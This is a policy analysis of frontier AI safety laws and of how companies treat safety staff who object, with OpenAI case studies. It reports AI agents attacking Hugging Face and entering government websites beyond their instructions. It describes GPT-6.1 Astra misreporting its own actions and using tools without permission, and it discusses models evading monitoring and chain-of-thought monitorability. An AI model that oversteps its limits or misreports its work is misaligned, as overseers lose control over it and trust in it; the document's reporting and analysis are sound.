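In September 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at the most capable models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The company decides most of what goes into the plan, so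 this is a form of management-based regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to check their claims.

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois copy much of SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but Meta has refused.

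| Power | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the board | Directors see anonymous reports at least quarterly | Same as California | None | The Code suggests a board committee to oversee risk |
| Protection from retaliation | Some safety staff who report catastrophic risks; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Some safety staff; others rely on general employment law | Only general employment law | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act |
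| Required signature | None | Only the outside auditor's | None | Only for "high-risk" systems, and the company chooses who signs |
| Stop authority | None | None | None | None over a developer's release |
| Independence and resources | None | Auditors assess the "empowerment" of senior staff from 2028 | None | The Code asks for both |

### Which employees can report what

SB 53 bars frontier developers from having a rule or contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain dangers, or retaliating against an employee who does so (text on FindLaw). The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a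 catastrophic risk.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to covered employees, whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors are not protected, though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

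To count as catastrophic, a risk has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't have to be reported. It adds that even a very large cyberattack doesn't count if a human directs it.

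The engineer in the Monday launch example could hardly claim that an unexplained test result threatens 50 lives. They would have a better argument if the company had promised in its framework to investigate serious anomalies before every release. Launching on Monday would then violate the framework and therefore SB 53. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including those who aren't covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI considers this increase in what staff can report to be SB 53's major success. But their protection then depends on what the company has promised in writing, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer has to publish its reasons for materially changing its framework, but not for writing a vague one in the first place.

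An earlier, broader version of SB 53 protected employees in general if they reported a "critical risk" or misstatements about how the company managed such risks, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The best argument for the narrower version is that staff who manage these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. Other employees can still report a breach of the law. But a product engineer who notices a danger that breaks no law now has to persuade a covered employee to report it.

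California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. An employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat, because the court can award damages or order the company to stop retaliating, and much of the burden of proof falls on the employer.

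The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words as California's law to define who is protected and what they can report. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these don't apply to retaliation, and the Act doesn't give employees a right to sue. Someone who lost their job would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, without requiring 50 potential victims.

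The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect in October 2026. It does not cover the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and it limits fines to $1,000 per violation. Read literally, it forbids rules and contracts that allow managers to retaliate against someone who reports a catastrophic risk, but not the retaliation itself, though a court might interpret it as forbidding both.

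New York's AI law doesn't protect employees. Lawmakers removed a section that covered employees, contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general statute still covers staff, and it applies even when a danger breaks no law and isn't catastrophic. Ordinary employment law may therefore protect a safety engineer in New York or Illinois better than California's AI law protects one there.

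### How quickly a warning reaches the board

California and Illinois require large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share that report with the director.

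These reports put directors on notice, but can reach them too late to affect a launch. If reports arrive evenly through the year and the board sees them only once a quarter, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. The safety team in the example wanted a four-week delay, so the model could be on sale before any director read the warning. Requiring the company to show the board every unresolved report before a release would prevent this without giving anyone a veto.

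Anonymity may not protect the engineer either. Few people at a company will have seen a particular test result, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid managers from trying to work out who reported it. An employee may use the reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, someone with only a good-faith belief could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under this part of the Act.

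### Signed statements and named officers

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the closest American lawmakers have come to requiring an executive's signature. It would have required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most pro-regulatory state bills have failed, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice have become law.

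SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But it doesn't require any executive to certify these statements personally, so a chief executive has less reason than under Sarbanes-Oxley to ask engineers to certify the information behind them.

Illinois's law may eventually put some pressure on companies to give safety officers real power. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report must cover the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law, and the company must publish a redacted version. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look at whether these people have enough authority and resources, and suggests that companies could appoint a chief AI safety officer.

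In the bank studies, the chief risk officers associated with lower risk were those with high pay and rank, so auditors have reason to check more than whether a company has a safety officer. They could learn more by asking how often management overruled the officer and what happened afterwards.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must first sign a declaration that the system meets the law's requirements. The declaration must include the signer's name and position, but the Act doesn't specify who has to sign, so a company could replace a reluctant signer with a willing one. The requirement doesn't apply to the release of a general-purpose model.

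The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also come closest to giving staff the authority to stop a system. Companies must design these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The overseer normally works for the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer screening applicants, and can halt that system but not its developer's next release. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a release, but that power is part of the company's agreement with California's attorney general, and no AI statute requires it.

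### Europe's Code of Practice and whistleblower directive

The Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on who should be responsible for safety. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, monitoring how well the company manages them, and checking that the whole process works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

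In the Monday launch example, the safety team would have a stronger claim to the computing time it needs for more tests. An executive with no product to launch could support the team's request for a delay but couldn't impose one. The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including letting staff challenge decisions and "not retaliating in any form" against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. These are examples of what a good company does, so a worker who loses their job would have to seek a remedy outside the Code.

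Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and extends to relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive also protects workers who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure.

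The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so in principle, like most American statutes, it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer who reasonably believes that the company is about to release a model without investigating a serious danger can report this as a breach of that duty. A vaguer duty lets employees connect more dangers to it, but makes it harder to be sure in advance that a court will agree.

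### Models that never leave the company

Many of these rules apply only when a company releases a model. Illinois requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a new model to write its software and do its research for months without publishing the report. If the model can escape the company's control, public release may be too late for the safety team to object.

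American state laws partly address the risks from unreleased models. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 includes the development and use of a model, so a covered employee can report a danger from a model the company has never released. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Illinois will require companies to describe in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively".

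The duty to report incidents has a wider gap. In California and Illinois, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 physically hurt no one, so it would count only under another part of the definition. One such part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

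European law has a similar gap. The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the market, and its recitals suggest that a model used only for internal work may not count as placed on the market if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

A law that required a safety officer's signature only before a public release would have the same weakness. The law could also require a signature before the company gives a model access to the company's computers or lets it run unsupervised. But the officer would then have many more decisions to make, most of them routine, and a chief executive who wanted to avoid delays might press the officer to approve them without much thought.

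### What Congress has proposed

Federal whistleblower protection would help most where state law is weakest. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current proposals. The bill would protect reports inside and outside the company, and employers couldn't make staff agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration.

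The phrase is almost identical to California's "specific and substantial danger", but employees in California must also show a catastrophic risk. An employee who thought a model might kill 20 people could have a claim under Grassley's bill but not under that part of SB 53. Government employees have had this standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe. Courts do consider how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. The engineer with an unexplained result could probably say little about the first two, so even this bill might not protect them.

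In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. A discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, was released the same month and also includes whistleblower provisions, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

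The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced one part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act, without whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident, but it doesn't stop a company from firing an employee for making a report.

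The bill could still help safety staff indirectly. As in Illinois, auditors would assess the "empowerment" of senior personnel. They would also have a right of access to the company's staff, whereas the Illinois law mentions only materials. An engineer who is afraid to call a regulator might still answer an auditor's questions honestly. Any loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to stop a model would therefore belong to the government, and outside auditors and evaluators would provide the required signatures.

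However, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The state bans on retaliation might survive, but they protect people who report breaches of these laws. If state law no longer required developers to follow a framework, an employee who reported a developer for breaking its framework could lose that protection, and the bill contains no replacement.

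Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Critics objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it harder to stop a dangerous model than under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to reword the part about which state laws the bill would override. The debate has hardly addressed the powers of the company's own safety staff, focusing instead on those of officials and outside evaluators.

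By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals and was still working on the defence bill. The FRONTIER Act was pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Bills that haven't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Internal auditors and licensed engineers

Some scholars want to change the structure of AI companies or the status of their employees. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* that AI companies adopt a model common in banking. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is a risk or compliance team that advises and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

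In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture than they get from management, and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to. In the Monday launch example, auditors might have discovered months earlier that the company routinely released models with unexplained test results, and told the board. They wouldn't decide whether to delay the launch, but if they had done their job well, the directors would already know about the pattern when they received the safety team's request.

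Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Recognising them is hard in a field where experts disagree about which tests matter. Directors can also hear about a risk and tolerate it, as happened at MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank. The EU's Code of Practice adopts much of this model, with separate roles for managing risks, monitoring them and providing assurance to the board, so Europe may provide some evidence on whether it works for AI.

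In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma went much further, proposing that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors need one to practise medicine. The profession would set technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline members who ignored them. Sharma argued that many engineers don't know how to build safer systems or are told not to, and that licensing would give engineers more control over how companies design their systems.

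A licensed engineer could refuse to work on an unsafe release by pointing out that they could lose the right to practise, just as a Qualified Person can when refusing to certify a batch of medicine. Licensing would help even if the employer had no safety officer, and the engineer could take the licence to another company. It would probably work best for established uses of AI, where the profession can agree on standards. An engineer who sees an odd test result in a new model may have no standard to cite.

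Licensing has drawbacks too. Members of a profession can use it to keep out competitors, and if most of them work for a few large companies, their standards may suit those companies. If one engineer refuses, a company could look for a more compliant one, as a drug maker might look for another Qualified Person, unless the law required the company to disclose the first refusal. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer of the people involved in building a model will hold a licence that they could lose.

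## What has happened when AI safety staff objected or asked for delay?

The record of OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, is the clearest test so far of stop authority at a frontier developer.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, could have objected. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms on which he agreed not to.

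Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission (to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) when they decide safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders. Paragraph 9 places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can demand safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release.

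Under paragraph 11, the product team in the Monday launch example could not end the argument by showing that the model had passed every required test, because the committee could act on an odd result that no threshold covers. Paragraph 8 lowers the cost of delay in the earlier inequality because the committee has to ignore stockholders' losses, though it could still count the public's loss if a useful product arrives late.

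The agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court, and the nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. These terms make the committee's power harder to withdraw than an ordinary company policy. But directors hold that power, and the agreement gives an engineer who finds an odd result no right to take it to them, so a manager who controls what the committee hears could still keep the result from it.

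Kolter testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes the testimony. Kolter added that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

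This is the best public evidence that such a body uses its power. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays caused them little trouble. The informal requests may have mattered more than the two formal ones, because a company that expects the committee to ask for certain data has a reason to collect it early.

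Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee OpenAI, although it has hired people to help give away money. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit may not have insisted on getting them. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, though the agreement requires a second within a year of the restructuring. Most of the directors who could insist would therefore be making demands of a company whose board they sit on.

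Nor is it publicly known whether the committee had heard about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

An approval right is also worth little if somebody else can decide that a model doesn't need approval. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she didn't believe he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, and the events she described predate the 2025 agreement. But the agreement may still allow something similar, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it counts as "safety and security" matters.

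### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of concerns raised by its researchers. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, since it didn't always tell users honestly what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

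News organisations disagreed about how much the researchers had achieved. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. According to Zeff, the company had cancelled the release and would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

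The researchers raised their concerns when OpenAI's management had its own reasons to wait. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and industry leaders were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model that was more inclined to exceed its instructions could have seriously harmed the company. The same objection might have failed without these pressures, or if a rival had been about to launch a better model.

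The researchers could also point to test results that were worse than the previous model's, which are easier to defend as grounds for concern than a result nobody can explain. The press accounts report that researchers raised concerns and the company agreed, and they don't mention a committee vote or an attempt to override anyone. Because managers listened in this case, it isn't evidence of what happens when managers don't want to listen.

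OpenAI had released the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, despite another concern. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Some OpenAI researchers worried that this method was becoming less reliable, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three critics of the company, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later and that the model is, by the company's own account, harder to monitor.

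Customers may explain part of the difference. They don't want an agent that lies about its work or does things they never asked for, so fixing those faults also improves the product. Poor monitorability mostly troubles people looking for rare and dangerous behaviour. Not For Private Gain also mentions a rumour that the technique that causes it makes the model smarter and cheaper to run. If that is right, what OpenAI's researchers wanted for GPT-6.1 also helped the company, just as the caution of the risk managers in Berg's study of mortgages saved their own bank money. With GPT-6, they were asking the company to give up an advantage to protect other people.

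### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, three days after the announcement about GPT-6.1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

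OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It hasn't published details of what each person did.

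The three deny that they did anything outside their jobs. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also denied leaking information to a news site that had written about less monitorable models. Each had a separate explanation:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
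- Balesni was seeking agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says that the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

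These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The three don't deny sharing documents or opening the email, and OpenAI doesn't deny that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. The two sides disagree about whether the three went beyond what the rules allowed, and outsiders haven't seen the rules or the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since an investigation of a cyberattack can reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. But if the company was still writing its policies at the time, as the letter says, an employee could have broken one without knowing it existed.

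The dismissals drew suspicion because they became public two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and colleagues argue that the company had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR. The dates could be a coincidence if OpenAI's investigation had been under way for some time.

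The law might not help the three much even if their account is right. California's AI statute doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR, so they would probably have to show that OpenAI punished them for concerns they had raised inside the company. OpenAI could then try to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.

The whistleblowers don't appear to have sued. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the main official response has been a letter of 31 October in which twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models until there is independent oversight. The letter doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

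The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The company may have good reasons not to publish details about individuals, but without those details, a researcher who talks to evaluators every week can't tell which conduct to avoid, and the safest choice is to say less. That would also hurt the Safety and Security Committee, which depends on what staff are willing to report. The 2025 agreement, which lets the committee halt a model, doesn't mention any power to stop a dismissal.

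### Other disputed dismissals

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had criticised its security in an internal memo. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a different document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president for product policy the month before. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

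xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faces a similar accusation. A former engineer claims that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He sued in a California court in June 2026. The claims are only allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its emails, which would be better evidence than rival statements to the press.

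The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Korbak both involved contact with outside researchers. AI safety staff need this contact more than most employees, because much of the expertise is in universities and nonprofits. If a company's confidentiality rules are broad, its safety researchers will often have broken one. A manager who wants to fire a troublesome researcher can then probably find a genuine violation, while a company that fires a researcher for carelessness can look as if it is silencing a critic. Clear written rules about what staff may share, and with whom, would protect honest employers and employees.

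### Who the safety teams answer to

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

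Many safety researchers left during this period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. He suspected others had left because they, like him, thought the company wasn't ready for what it was close to building. But he was guessing at their motives, and some may have left for better offers.

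In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

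After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing did the reverse with the engineers who approve its designs. A researcher who reports to the head of research may hesitate to criticise a model that the department has spent a year building. But Chen's argument has some merit, because a safety team can change a model more easily before the company has finished training it. The decision on GPT-6.1, about two months after the merger, suggests that safety staff could still stop a release under the new arrangement, at least when management was already worried.

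Anthropic gives much of this responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, the officer approves relevant decisions to train or release models and must promptly tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to intimidate or replace, and in the bank studies, high-ranking risk officers were associated with lower risk. However, Kaplan also helps lead the research he has to judge, so he may miss the same dangers as the people building the models.

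Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, committees such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The company's own leaders run these committees.

OpenAI's committee has a more independent chair than Kaplan or DeepMind's councils, but its part-time members know less about the company's daily work. There is no well-known case of Anthropic's officer or one of DeepMind's councils refusing a release that the chief executive wanted.

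### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, whom the press has called an Anthropic whistleblower, worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and wasn't a member of the company's safety staff. He resigned in September 2026 with a public letter warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and got three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

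Coxon's best-known testimony was to the New York City Council. Its speaker invited him to a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI safeguards, where representatives of large AI companies were also due to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's warning was mainly a judgement about where the industry was heading, so a court might not treat it as a protected report of wrongdoing. It probably carried weight because he gave up his job to make it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open disagreement, at least from senior staff.

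Coxon resigned and spoke out publicly, combining what Hirschman calls exit and voice. He reached far more people than an internal memo would have, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". But his resignation isn't known to have delayed any model, and he can no longer object to future models from inside the company.

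### Objections that nobody hears about

If a safety team asks for four more weeks and management agrees, the public usually doesn't hear about it, because nobody outside the company knew the original date. An objection is more likely to become news if it ends in a dismissal or an angry resignation. Public cases therefore tend to make safety staff look less influential than they are.

The public record is also biased in the other direction, towards cases where the company listened. A company may announce that it cancelled a release for safety reasons, since this makes it look responsible, but it has no reason to announce that it overrode its safety team. Employees who lose an argument often keep quiet because they want to stay or because they own shares in the company.

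Publicly known cases alone don't show how often management accepts safety staff's objections, because accepted and rejected objections may become public at different rates. Suppose safety teams raise 100 serious objections in a year and the public hears about five, of which management accepted one and rejected four. Management could have accepted 80 of the 100, with 1 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 rejected objections becoming public. Or it could have accepted only 10, with 1 of those 10 and 4 of the 90 rejected objections becoming public.

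Even a full list of objections would leave out concerns that employees never raised, so a company that overruled no objections could have either attentive managers or staff who were afraid to object. OpenAI could provide some of the missing information in the annual public report that its agreement with California requires. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose when the Safety and Security Committee delayed a model or demanded a safeguard, and what the company told the committee about earlier incidents. To judge the committee's influence, the public would also need to know how often safety staff had asked for a delay before the committee became involved, and how often management had refused.

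## Do such rules work better than direct mandates?

Hardly any study directly compares rules that empower cautious employees with direct mandates. A fair test would need two groups of similar companies that pose the same danger, with a direct mandate for one group and more power for cautious employees in the other. Legislatures rarely create such groups, because they usually apply one kind of rule to a whole industry, or both at once, as with the German plants whose environmental officers checked compliance with a permit.

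Direct mandates haven't had much testing either, so they aren't a proven benchmark. Relatively few researchers have evaluated the effects of the American technology standards for toxic air pollution, mainly because detailed data are missing, according to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*. The closest evidence comes from pollution and employment discrimination, where governments have made companies write plans, put someone in charge or submit to inspections.

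### Plans and promises

In the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce their toxic chemicals. Under this form of management-based regulation, each factory reviewed its production and set its own goals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. The factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) describes an earlier version of the research, in which the difference in releases was nearly 60,000 pounds per factory.

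That figure is hard to translate into harm prevented. A few very large factories can dominate an average in pounds, and some chemicals may be far more dangerous per pound than others. Factories also report their own releases. Most importantly, other pollution laws applied whether or not a state required planning. The study is therefore good evidence that planning adds something to direct mandates, but it can't show that planning could replace them.

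A larger reduction may not last, because a factory will probably identify the cheapest savings in its first plan and have fewer left to find later. But Coglianese and Nash summarise a discussion in which some experts expected the biggest gains to come late, when a company designs its next product or production line.

Requiring companies to plan can work even without requiring a result, because looking for improvements costs money and managers may not bother to look even if they would profit from what they found. Once the law has made them look, they tend to adopt the changes that pay for themselves. The same experts doubted that planning alone would persuade a company to make a large investment or change its business. Similarly, a safety plan wouldn't give an AI company a reason to abandon a profitable technique that makes its models harder to monitor.

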